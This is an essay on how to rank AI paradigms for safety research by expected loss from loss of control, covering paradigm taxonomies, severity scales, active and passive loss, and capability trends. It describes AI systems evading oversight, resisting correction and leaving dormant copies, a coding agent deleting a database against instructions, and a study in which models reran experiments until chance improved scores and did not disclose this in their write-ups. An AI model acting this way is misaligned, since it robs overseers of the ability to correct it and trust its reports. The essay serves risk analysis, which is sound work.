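# How to choose which AI paradigm deserves priority in safety research

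## AI paradigms, loss of control and expected loss

An AI paradigm is a lasting commitment to a family of techniques and to a picture of what an AI system is. In one paradigm, programmers write down facts and rules for a computer to reason with. In another, a computer adjusts itself until its outputs fit a large set of examples. A third combines these two approaches, and some researchers hope to develop a fourth that copies the way a brain learns. One of the worst harms that safety researchers consider is loss of control, in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. If some paradigms are more likely to lead to this than others, it matters which ones safety researchers spend their time on.

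Comparing paradigms by their risks became a funded research project in 2018. *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) reports that the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, awarded ten grants that year worth about $2 million in total. One grant gave $220,000 to a project led by José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. The project studied artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or outperform people across all cognitive tasks. CSER's *Paradigms of Artificial General Intelligence and Their Associated Risks* states the project's premise that benefits and risks "materialise very differently" under different paradigms. The investigators used generality, the range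 of tasks a system can handle, as their measure. They asked, for instance, which trade-offs are safe between a general system of limited capability and a narrower, more capable one.

Their project did not rank paradigms by expected loss, which is the probability of each bad outcome times its severity, summed over all the outcomes. No established method does this for whole paradigms. Parts of such a method exist in separate studies, and anyone who wants the ranking has to combine them.

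### The main paradigms

Olympiad mathematics is a convenient place to see the differences, because researchers have attacked it under three paradigms.

Symbolic AI reasons with explicitly written facts, rules and logic. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (Duan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent example, HAGeo, a program that proves geometry theorems. HAGeo stores rules of the form "if these relations hold, this one holds too" and applies them to a figure by brute force. If this does not produce the target statement, the program adds new points to the figure and applies the rules again. Hand-written heuristics pick most of the points, favoring, for example, a midpoint that lies on an existing circle. HAGeo contains no neural network and runs on ordinary processors, yet it solves 28 of 30 geometry problems from past International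 Mathematical Olympiads, the leading contest for high-school students.

Machine learning fits a system's behaviour to data or reward, so nobody has to write the behaviour out. Its dominant form, deep learning, uses neural networks, which consist of layers of simple connected units. A training algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections (the weights) when the network makes mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, contrasts this with older methods, in which programmers had to code the patterns that the layers now learn during training. Google's Gemini Deep Think is an example of a deep learning system. According to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), it reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad by working entirely in natural language, and earned full credit on each of the five problems it solved.

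Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which training rewards the results of a system's actions, not whether its answers match examples, so a comparison of risks needs to treat it separately. DQN, a program from 2015, learned to play video games by trial and error, with the score as its reward. It played very well without any model of the game world. Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics* that a system like this cannot anticipate that an action will lead to a dangerous outcome, such as the death of the player's character.

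Neurosymbolic systems combine learned components with explicit symbolic reasoning. AlphaGeometry2, which Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) presented in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, runs in a loop. A symbolic engine derives every fact it can from the figure. If the goal is not among them, a language model generates one or more extra points, and the engine runs again. The system solves 42 of 50 olympiad problems from 2000 to 2024. *AI for Mathematics* (2026) attributes this division of labour to the fact that purely symbolic deduction cannot introduce new geometric objects. However, HAGeo uses heuristics to add them, so the source of new points does not have to be neural.

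The last two paradigms take the brain as their model, and neither has produced a working example. Brain-like AGI would be a general AI that learns by principles similar to those of the human brain, without copying any particular person's brain. Whole brain emulation means running a detailed copy of a particular brain on a computer, which nobody has done for a human brain. Present neural networks are neither, because their units only loosely resemble biological neurons. Researchers who expect general AI to come from extending known techniques, without new ideas about how intelligence works, call it prosaic AGI.

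The field leans heavily toward one paradigm. The strongest AI systems of late 2026 are large neural networks, which developers train on huge datasets and then partly by reinforcement learning. People increasingly use them as agents, which plan and act over many steps with little supervision, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor.

### Techniques and artefacts

The word "paradigm" is ambiguous. The Cambridge and Valencia project's own list of paradigms includes both reinforcement learning, which is a way of building systems, and oracles, which are systems that only answer questions, however they were built. Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2020) distinguish the two senses in *AI Paradigms and AI Safety*. A technique is a method for building a system, such as a neural network, logic programming or planning. An artefact is the kind of system that results, such as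 an agent, a classifier or a conversational system. In their terms, a commitment to certain techniques and artefacts is a paradigm if it lasts and a trend if it fades after a few years.

The paper's example of why this matters for safety is a classifier, a system that sorts inputs into categories. If a bank sorts loan applications with a small decision tree, an inspector can read off the reason for any refusal, because each branch is a plain condition, such as income below a set figure or more than a set number of missed payments. If the bank uses a deep neural network, the reason is spread across many weights, and finding it is a hard research problem. The artefact, a classifier, is the same in both cases, so the safety problem comes from pairing it with a deep neural network.

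A similar technique can also pose different risks in different artefacts. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues mention cars that drivers treat as agents able to drive themselves, when the cars are really "extenders" that assist a human driver. Some accidents may come from that confusion and have little to do with how the software was built. For loss of control, the artefact may well matter more than the technique. A neural network that only translates documents has few ways to escape human control, while the same network running as an agent with access to cloud computers has many more.

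Hernández-Orallo and colleagues drew up a list for each sense. They took the 14 technique categories from keywords in two earlier surveys of AI publications:

- four kinds of machine learning: general, declarative (rule learning and decision trees), parametric, and neural networks
- reinforcement learning, and probabilistic and Bayesian approaches
- knowledge representation and reasoning, planning and scheduling, and heuristics and combinatorial optimisation
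- evolutionary and nature-inspired methods, cognitive approaches, and multiagent systems and game theory
- natural language processing and information retrieval

For artefacts, they used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts propose answers separately and then revise them over several rounds until they converge. They wanted kinds of system that overlap as little as possible and that anyone could define without mentioning a technique, and they arrived at ten.

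| Artefact | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | perceives an environment and acts in it | self-driving car |
| Estimator | maps an input to an estimated output | medical diagnostic model |
| Provider | waits for requests and returns solutions | translation service |
| Dialoguer | holds a conversation | virtual tutor |
| Creator | builds new things from patterns or examples | generator of faces |
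| Extractor | searches a body of knowledge | web search engine |
| Organism | uses its surroundings to live and reproduce | intelligent computer worm |
| Optimiser | finds the best combination under constraints | train scheduler |
| Swarm | coordinates many independent units | drone swarm |
| Extender | augments another system's abilities, often a person's | memory aid for people with dementia |

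The artefact list is out of date in one respect. A general-purpose language model of 2026 can tutor a student, write a story, look things up and operate a computer, so one network fits four or five rows. Those rows now differ only in which of these jobs people give the network and what access they allow it.

### Hybrids and the edges of a category

AlphaGeometry2 is hard to place in a single technique category because it depends on both a symbolic engine and a language model. The engine alone solves 16 of the 50 problems, and adding the language model raises the total to 42. But the language model was trained on roughly 300 million synthetic theorems that the engine generated, and the system also needs the engine to derive proofs reliably.

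Evidence from related systems is mixed on whether the learned or the symbolic part is needed. When Duan and colleagues had a fast symbolic engine add points at random, with no learning, it solved 25 of the 30 problems in an older test set. The first AlphaGeometry, which used a neural network, had also reported 25, but Duan and colleagues found an error in one of those proofs. On this test, then, random choice and a fast engine could replace the learned part of that system. Chervonyi and colleagues, however, found that their language models could write full proofs, and concluded that such models could potentially work without symbolic tools. By the summer of 2025, Gemini Deep Think and a model from OpenAI had reached gold-medal level in natural language, so a research line that would have been classed as neurosymbolic in 2024 had moved into plain machine learning.

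The same difficulty affects the systems that matter most for loss of control. A language model that writes a program, runs it and reads the result is using explicit symbolic computation. "Neurosymbolic" can reasonably be defined broadly enough to include every such agent, or narrowly enough to exclude almost all of them.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues let their technique categories overlap because AI is full of combinations, and they split machine learning into several categories because it is so large. Neurosymbolic systems and whole brain emulation have no category of their own. These choices are sensible for counting publications, where one paper can fall under two headings without harm, but less suitable for adding up risks, because the risk from a system under two headings is counted twice. Any list of paradigms is also partly a choice, and it will go out of date. Hernández-Orallo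 and colleagues thought that a 1998 division of all of AI into behaviourist, agent and artificial-life paradigms no longer fitted the field.

An alternative is to describe systems by their traits instead of by paradigm. The 2019 survey by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues lists traits that affect safety, including whether a system runs for long periods without a reset, which gives it time to drift from its specification or carry out a long plan, whether it is disposed to modify itself, and whether an operator can halt it or change its goals while it runs. Traits are closer to the causes of harm than paradigms are. However, people fund, teach and staff research by paradigm, and researchers cannot inspect the traits of a system that does not exist yet. A paradigm label is useful to the extent that it predicts these traits.

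### What counts as loss of control

Authors define loss of control differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it strictly: nobody controls at least one general-purpose AI system any longer, and getting that control back would be impossible or extremely costly. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI uses a broader definition, which refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, 2025). *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that this wording does not imply that the loss is irreversible. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses a still broader definition, under which control is lost once developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour.

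Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, object that most of this literature never defines control. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On their account, enough disruption can make people lose control without any AI gaining it, and systems far below superintelligence could cause that much disruption.

The definition of loss of control can bias a comparison of paradigms before anyone has looked at the evidence. If unpredictability is enough, neural networks start at a large disadvantage to a rule-based system whose every step is legible, because their developers cannot fully foresee what behaviour training will produce. Under the strict definition, an unpredictable system that stays easy to switch off has not escaped control. The strict definition is better for setting priorities between paradigms because it picks out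 the outcomes that people could not correct afterwards. Milder failures still matter, and can be classed by severity under separate names.

Loss of control can be active or passive. In active loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that undermine oversight. In passive loss of control, people hand over important decisions, because of competitive pressure or trust in the systems, until they can no longer take them back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* analyses only active loss and names three conditions for it. The systems must have sufficient capabilities, such as evading oversight, executing long-term plans and blocking countermeasures. They must have a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully. People must also deploy them where they have, or can gain, the access to do damage. Passive loss does not require the capabilities for evading oversight. Officials' excessive trust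 in a symbolic system could in principle cause it, so a ranking of paradigms by their risk of active loss may not hold for passive loss.

### Expected loss

Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Some consider it implausible, and others think the extinction of humanity a possible result. When the probability is uncertain and the harm could be extreme, neither number means much without the other, and the usual remedy is to multiply them. Some AI developers already use a coarse version, the risk matrix, which sorts risks by likelihood and impact. They apply it to their own models. Stretching the idea to a whole paradigm gives a product of three factors:

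**Expected loss = P(C) × P(L | C) × S**

P(C) is the probability that, by some fixed date, the paradigm produces dangerously capable systems, meaning systems able to undermine human control. P(L | C) is the probability that people lose control, given that such systems exist. S is the average severity if they do. A loss of control could have different outcomes, so S is the sum of each outcome's severity multiplied by its probability, given loss. Suppose severity runs from 0 to 100, and a loss of control has a 75% chance of an outcome rated 20 and a 25% chance of an outcome rated 100. Then S is (0.75 × 20) + (0.25 × 100) = 40, and the less likely outcome accounts for 25 of those 40 points.

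The three conditions for active loss fit the formula fairly well. Capability belongs to P(C), while propensity and deployment belong to P(L | C). But deployment also affects S, because a system with authority over an energy grid can do more damage than one without it. An estimator who raises P(L | C) because of careless deployment should therefore consider whether to raise S too.

The formula can also quantify the problem with category boundaries. The invented figures below set P(L | C) at 10% and S at 40 for every paradigm, so that only the boundaries affect the results. P(C) here is the chance that a paradigm is the first to produce dangerously capable systems, which keeps the categories from overlapping. The 8% missing from the P(C) total covers brain-based designs and the possibility that nobody builds such systems.

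| Category | P(C) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Neurosymbolic systems | 35% | 1.40 |
| Neural networks trained by reinforcement | 30% | 1.20 |
| Other machine learning | 25% | 1.00 |
| Symbolic AI | 2% | 0.08 |

With four rows, neurosymbolic systems have the highest expected loss. If the two machine learning rows are merged, as many authors would do, machine learning leads by a wide margin, with a P(C) of 55% and an expected loss of 2.20. Another option is to keep the four rows but count a language model that runs code as a language model. If that moves 10 percentage points from the neurosymbolic row to the reinforcement learning row, expected loss falls to 1.00 for neurosymbolic systems and rises to 1.60 for reinforcement learning. Each reclassification changes the ranking even though the underlying risks stay the same.

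The total is 3.68 under all three arrangements, but the ranking changes. This suggests working out the ranking at more than one level of grouping and trusting only the parts of the order that stay the same. The total stays fixed only because the categories are mutually exclusive. If two paradigms could both produce dangerous systems by the chosen date, the probability for the merged category would be the sum of their probabilities minus the probability that both do, and adding the rows would overstate the risk.

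Ranking paradigms by the size of the danger would not settle where research should go, even if the ranking stayed the same however the paradigms were grouped. A funder needs to know the marginal value of research, meaning how much expected loss one more unit of effort would remove. A paradigm can be very dangerous but offer researchers nothing useful to do yet, or already have so many people working on it that one more adds little. The competition that funded the Cambridge and Valencia project used similar reasoning. Under the Future of Life Institute's *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017), reviewers were to rate proposals by expected positive impact per dollar, and the criteria included a high product of the likelihood and importance of success. The institute also wanted research that would otherwise go undone, and told applicants that a good candidate for its money would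 generally be a poor one for the usual science funders.

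## Grading how severe a loss of control is

The expected-loss formula requires a number for severity, which means deciding how much worse one loss of control is than another. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, built a scale for this in *The Loss of Control Playbook* by grading scenarios written by others.

### Twelve scenarios on two axes

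Stix and colleagues searched 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies for passages that explained, as a story or a detailed argument, how an AI system could bring about some outcome. Forty of these scenarios fitted at least one of four definitions of loss of control from governance documents. Only 12 of those described the outcome concretely enough for the team to estimate its cost.

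Each of the 12 events has two grades, one for severity and one for persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard the harm is to interrupt, which includes both stopping the AI system from doing more damage and halting any process it has already started. Persistence does not include how hard it is to repair the damage afterwards.

The team used economic cost as a proxy for both axes. Studies of blackouts, heatwaves and recessions suggest that a disaster usually costs more if it hurts more people more badly or takes longer to stop. For some scenarios the team borrowed a published estimate of a similar disaster, and for others it did its own rough calculation. In one scenario, AI systems in charge of power grids impose rolling blackouts. The team assumed that 5–15% of electricity demand in the United States and the European Union would go unmet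 for three months, and priced each missing megawatt-hour at $10,000 to $15,000. For extinction, it averaged $600 trillion, from a 2004 calculation by Richard Posner, who valued a life at $50,000, and $487 trillion, the total wealth of the world.

The scores below follow from the team's formula, which sets $1 at 0 and $550 trillion at 100.

| Scenario | Estimated cost | Score | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
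| AI system steals money to bribe and harass people | $3 billion | 64 | Bounded |
| Email assistant makes its users anxious and distrustful | $6.3 billion a year | 66 | Bounded |
| AI-run power grids impose blackouts | $2.3 trillion | 84 | Bounded |
| AI-directed forces escalate a US–China conflict | $5.5 trillion | 86 | Bounded |
| Security AI locks administrators out of infrastructure | $13.3 trillion | 89 | Bounded |
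| Engineered pandemic as costly as COVID-19 | $14.4 trillion | 89 | Bounded |
| Shutting down runaway automated production wrecks the economy | $16.7 trillion | 90 | Bounded |
| Engineered pandemic kills about 30% of humanity | $120 trillion | 96 | Bounded |
| Human extinction (four scenarios) | $543.5 trillion | 100 | Strict |

The last column gives the degree of loss of control. Stix and colleagues distinguish three:

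- **Deviation** causes limited harm and is easy to contain, as when a coding agent deletes a database against instructions.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage, but people can still contain it, perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is as severe as possible and permanent, with extinction as the main example.

Stix and colleagues set the line between deviation and bounded loss at $1.4 billion. This is the inflation-adjusted value of the $1 billion in losses at which a 2011 US government risk assessment counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event. They set the line between bounded and strict loss at existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. They found no published dollar value for this, so the line on their graph is only illustrative.

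None of the 12 scenarios is a deviation. Stix and colleagues infer that researchers do not use "loss of control" for such small events. They may be right, but people also have little reason to write detailed scenarios about minor mishaps. The counts also don't measure probability, which Stix and colleagues did not try to estimate.

Its members call the taxonomy "approximate rather than numerically sharp", and they suspect that extinction is overrepresented because it is easy to put a figure on. The most serious limit is that they could not estimate persistence separately, so they gave each scenario the same figure on both axes of the graph. But a loss of control can be persistent without being severe. Computer viruses, for example, have spread for decades in ways that nobody can fully reverse, and the internet still works.

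Cost is also a poor measure of some harms. In the email scenario, people slowly become too distrustful to communicate openly. The team assumed that anxiety disorders would rise by one percentage point among American adults and counted only the medical bills. Stix and colleagues suggest health or wellbeing as alternative measures, though these would first need adapting to AI scenarios.

Calculating expected loss requires the dollar figures, because the severity scores are logarithmic. Suppose one paradigm has a 10% chance of leading to the $3 billion theft and another has a 5% chance of leading to extinction. Multiplying the scores by the probabilities gives 6.4 for the theft and 5.0 for extinction, so the theft looks worse. In dollars, the expected loss is $300 million for the theft and about $27 trillion for extinction. Severity in the formula has to be linear, so that an outcome rated 100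 is five times as bad as one rated 20.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, instead asks whether regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. He points out that people might survive an irreversible loss of control, either in a permanent dystopia or with no influence over their future. The Playbook assigns no separate value to these outcomes. Two of its four extinction scenarios come from arguments about permanent disempowerment, which the team gave the same value as extinction because the people who made those arguments considered extinction a likely form of disempowerment. A severity scale would be more useful with a separate grade for outcomes that people survive but cannot reverse.

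### Whose control, and over what

A dollar figure does not identify who has lost control, or of what. Chin and colleagues define control in terms of setting and achieving goals, so applying their definition requires specifying both. The definition excludes goals that would be met regardless, such as the sun rising, and goals achieved through luck, such as winning the lottery.

Chin and colleagues list four requirements for control. A person or group must be able to set and change goals. They need a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. They need enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbs their plans. The parts of the system they rely on must also have compatible goals. Even present-day AI can damage any of these. For example, if people flood a court with AI-generated fake evidence, the court may no longer be able to check what it receives.

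On this view, control always belongs to a particular person or group, such as a company or humanity, and exists at a particular level. A court may lose control of its caseload while the country keeps control of its laws. A grader should therefore record whose goals an outcome blocks, and whether those people can still achieve their more important goals.

The definition is very broad, and Chin and colleagues accept that losses of control, as they define them, have long been possible. It also has no unit for measuring severity, so it can't be used to work out how many overwhelmed courts are as bad as one blackout. It is more useful for checking whether a severity scale leaves out any harms than as a replacement for one.

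### Active, passive and gradual loss

Active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, may be harder to reverse than passive loss, in which people hand over control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* treats power-seeking AI as the most severe case because recovery is harder when a system resists correction than when it is merely unpredictable. Gruetzemacher adds that a hostile system can adapt to countermeasures and leave dormant copies on other devices, whereas an accidental process may stop once people break the connections that sustain it.

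Passive loss has no adversary, but it could last just as long. The best-known version is gradual disempowerment, an argument Jan Kulveit and colleagues made in 2025. Chin and colleagues summarise it this way: incentives could pull the economy, culture and the state away from what people want, until people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes this route to loss of control. Gruetzemacher describes people who have lost essential skills after long dependence on AI, or who cannot collectively decide to switch it off.

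The evidence for passive loss so far concerns individuals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which clinicians who had used AI for several months became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it. In an experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. These results show that people can come to rely on AI too much, but they do not establish the much larger claim that a society could become unable to reverse course.

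Passive loss of control is usually gradual, but active loss can be gradual too, since an AI system could undermine oversight over years. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* lists speed as a separate dimension. Gradual losses are hard to grade because people may not be able to tell when control ended.

Stix and colleagues left disempowerment out of their scale because it was too uncertain for their method, so anyone who uses the scale unchanged will score much of passive loss as zero. Adding disempowerment in dollars could make matters worse, because an economy run by AI might be richer than today's even if people had no say in it, and a purely economic measure would record a gain. To count this outcome as a loss, a grader has to treat loss of control as a harm in itself, as some of the literature does.

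### When the worst outcome dominates

Suppose a paradigm has a 50% chance of an outcome that causes 100 units of harm and a 0.1% chance of one that causes 1,000,000. The more likely outcome adds 0.5 × 100 = 50 units to the expected harm. The less likely one adds 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 units, about 95% of the total. Even if its probability were 20 times lower, it would still add as much as the more likely outcome.

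The worst outcome then determines which research looks worthwhile. Halving the chance of the likely outcome reduces expected harm by 25 units, while cutting the chance of the worst one from 0.1% to 0.09% reduces it by 100.

There are good reasons to accept this result. If one outcome is 10,000 times as bad as another, ignoring it because it is unlikely means accepting a much larger loss on average. People can also recover and learn from a bounded loss of control, which is impossible after extinction. Some of the experts cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly think loss of control is likely enough to deserve attention, given how severe it could be.

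Part of the case against is that the inputs are hard to estimate. It is very hard to tell a 0.1% risk from a 0.01% risk, yet using the lower figure cuts the total from 1,050 units to 150. The severity figure is uncertain too, and has no natural ceiling. The Playbook's wealth-based estimate of extinction leaves out everyone who would have been born later. Counting them could multiply the figure by thousands, and then almost nothing else in the comparison would matter. Philosophers call it "fanaticism" to let tiny chances of enormous stakes override everything else.

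A simple sum can also undervalue work on smaller losses. Stix and colleagues note that one degree of loss can lead to another, and that some deviations may be early warnings of something worse. Preventing a bounded loss may therefore also prevent a strict one.

These objections justify showing the worst outcome's contribution separately and trying several severity ratings for it, but they are not strong enough to justify leaving it out, especially since its probability may not be tiny. In the earlier example, average severity was 40 when the worse outcome, which had a 25% chance, was rated 100. Rating that outcome 10,000 instead raises the average to 2,515, of which the milder outcome supplies less than 1%.

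### Whether severity depends on the paradigm

Much of the severity of a loss of control depends on how a system is deployed rather than how it is built. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three deployment factors: how critical the surrounding systems are, what resources the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. Stix and colleagues similarly note that a military system that transcribes archived documents poses a very different risk from one that helps select targets, even if the software is the same. In their blackout scenario, the grid systems pursue the wrong objective and cut power to cities. A symbolic planner with the same objective and authority could presumably cause the same blackout.

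The formula accounts for differences in capability through P(C), the probability that a paradigm produces dangerously capable systems. Severity applies only to cases where such systems exist and people lose control of them. HAGeo, the symbolic geometry program, can do little damage because it can only prove theorems. But giving symbolic AI a lower severity because today's symbolic systems are weak would count the same weakness twice.

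A paradigm could still affect severity by changing how long the harm lasts. If engineers can read a system's rules, they may find the fault and stop the harm sooner than they could with a neural network. It is unclear how much this would help with a system capable enough to escape control, since it might have too many rules for anyone to read. A sensible default is to give every paradigm the same severity grade and depart from it only for a specific reason.

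If average severity is the same for every paradigm, whether 40 or 4,000, the ranking depends only on P(C) × P(L | C), the probability of losing control.

However, two paradigms with the same worst case can differ in average severity, because a loss of control may be more likely to reach that worst case under one than under the other. In the invented figures below, each of two paradigms has the same probability of loss as before, and the milder outcome is rated 20 for both.

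| | Neurosymbolic systems | Neural networks trained by reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of loss of control | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| Probability of the worst outcome, given loss | 25% | 30% |
| Expected loss if the worst outcome is rated 100 | 1.40 | 1.32 |
| Expected loss if the worst outcome is rated 10,000 | 88.0 | 90.4 |

Neurosymbolic systems rank first when the worst outcome is rated 420 or lower, and reinforcement learning ranks first when it is rated higher. At very high ratings, the order depends almost entirely on the overall probability of the worst outcome, which is 0.875% for neurosymbolic systems and 0.9% for reinforcement learning. Better estimates of those probabilities could therefore change the ranking, while a more precise severity rating would not.

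## Estimating which paradigm will produce dangerously capable systems

Four kinds of evidence can help estimate P(C), the chance that a paradigm is the first to produce dangerously capable systems: expert surveys, trends in what AI systems can do, arguments that an approach lacks some necessary ability, and the money and labour behind each approach. None yields a probability directly, so estimating P(C) always requires some judgement.

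### A survey from early 2025

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed its community for a report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). It received answers from 475 people, of whom 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. About 20% were students. On one question, 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI.

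The 76% is a share of people rather than a probability, so P(C) could still be substantial. If each of these doubters gave current approaches a 20% chance and the other 24% of respondents gave them 70%, the average would be (0.76 × 20%) + (0.24 × 70%) = 32%.

The figure may also come from well under 475 people, because respondents chose which themes to answer questions about. Just over 55% answered those on reasoning, and 36% answered those for another chapter, *AI Perception vs. Reality*.

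The question's wording is ambiguous. In early 2025, "scaling up current AI approaches" could mean only making language models larger, or it could include using reinforcement learning to train them to reason, which was then new. The question was also about AGI, but a system might be able to undermine human control while still being worse than people at many things.

According to The Decoder, the report's panel thought that current systems struggled with long-term planning and causal reasoning, could not learn continuously, and lacked a structured memory of past events.

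### What has happened since

The best-known measure of progress since then is the time horizon used by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) puts the longest horizon at about an hour in March 2025 and, on newer and harder tasks, at up to 27 hours in November 2026. It estimates that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which would multiply it by ten in a year. Longer horizons matter for loss of control because a system that evades oversight may have to carry out a long plan. They also weaken the grounds for the panel's doubt about long-term planning.

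Reanalyses of METR's time horizons support the trend better than the exact numbers. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily beyond that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

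A more serious objection is that the tasks differ from most real work. Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, points out that the graph covers only software tasks and requires only 50% success, which reveals little about reliability. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated horizons with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from her employer, the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard for an employee.

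Progress has been fastest where a computer can check the answer, because this makes it easy to reward a model for being right. Epoch AI looked for acceleration across several metrics and found it mostly in programming and mathematics. Models did worse on the newer METR tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

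Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 could invent a training technique. Each model had a strong existing method to improve on, 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, and no internet access. Owen and Bye compared the results with a technique that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced better scores, and disclosed little or nothing about this in their write-ups. Newer models that had probably seen the human paper still failed to match its technique. The test covered a single research problem, and Owen and Bye stress that models are improving exceptionally fast.

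Evidence from inside one developer is more favourable to AI systems as researchers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, with AI probably responsible for most of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how strong it is. In an evaluation based on less internal information, METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's newest models, could fully automate AI research. Both findings can be right, because a model can speed up research a great deal while people still decide what to try.

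The assessment led Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) to move their forecasts earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Previously, the forecaster with the shortest timeline gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group is small and relies heavily on METR's estimate, so its forecast adds little independent evidence.

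The shortcomings in judgement and reliability are a good reason to expect dangerous systems later than a simple extrapolation implies, but a weaker reason to expect them from another paradigm, since no rival does better at the same work. A forecaster who takes these shortcomings seriously should shift probability mostly to the outcome that no paradigm produces dangerous systems by the forecast date, rather than to a rival paradigm.

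### The cases for rival paradigms

Advocates of other paradigms mostly argue that current systems lack an ability that general intelligence requires, and that more training will not supply it. Even if they are right, current systems might become dangerous without the ability, or developers might add it without a new paradigm. For example, a language model that cannot update its weights while it works can still keep notes in a file, and its developer can release a retrained version every few months. It is not yet known whether this is a good enough substitute for continual learning.

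**Neurosymbolic AI.** Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for decades that neural networks are good at recognising patterns but unreliable in situations unlike their training data. Explicit rules do not have this weakness. The rule for multiplying two numbers, for example, works for numbers of any length. On this view, dependable general intelligence needs both learned patterns and explicit symbols. Many researchers agreed in early 2025, when 61.8% of those who answered AAAI's question thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic.

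By late 2026, systems with a built-in symbolic engine, such as AlphaGeometry2, had excelled in narrow fields with formal rules. The case for neurosymbolic AI looks much stronger if the term is defined broadly to include language models that write and run programs. Marcus can fairly count these models' success as support for combining neural and symbolic methods, but it does not point to developers or a kind of system other than those already leading.

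**World models.** Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, told journalists in early 2025 that scaling up language models would not produce human-level AI (Fortune, 2025). He argues that text contains little of what a child or an animal learns by watching the world. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed training a network to predict how the important features of a situation will change, without predicting every pixel. A planner could then try out actions in this world model and pick the ones that lead to its goal.

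Meta's V-JEPA 2, from 2025, follows this approach. It learned from more than a million hours of video and about 62 hours of robot recordings, and could then control robot arms to pick up and move objects in unfamiliar laboratories. This is an advance in learning from observation, but still far from managing a complicated project. An AI system could do much of what loss of control requires, such as breaking into computers or deceiving its overseers, without understanding physical objects well.

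*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by the leading reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton, argues that systems trained on human data will struggle to go beyond what people know. It proposes agents that act in the world over long periods and learn from the results. The best evidence for this approach is AlphaZero, which Silver's team at DeepMind presented in 2017. It started with only the rules of chess, Go and shogi, played against itself, and became stronger than the best existing programs. However, each game gave AlphaZero a clear result to learn from, which most real-world tasks don't provide.

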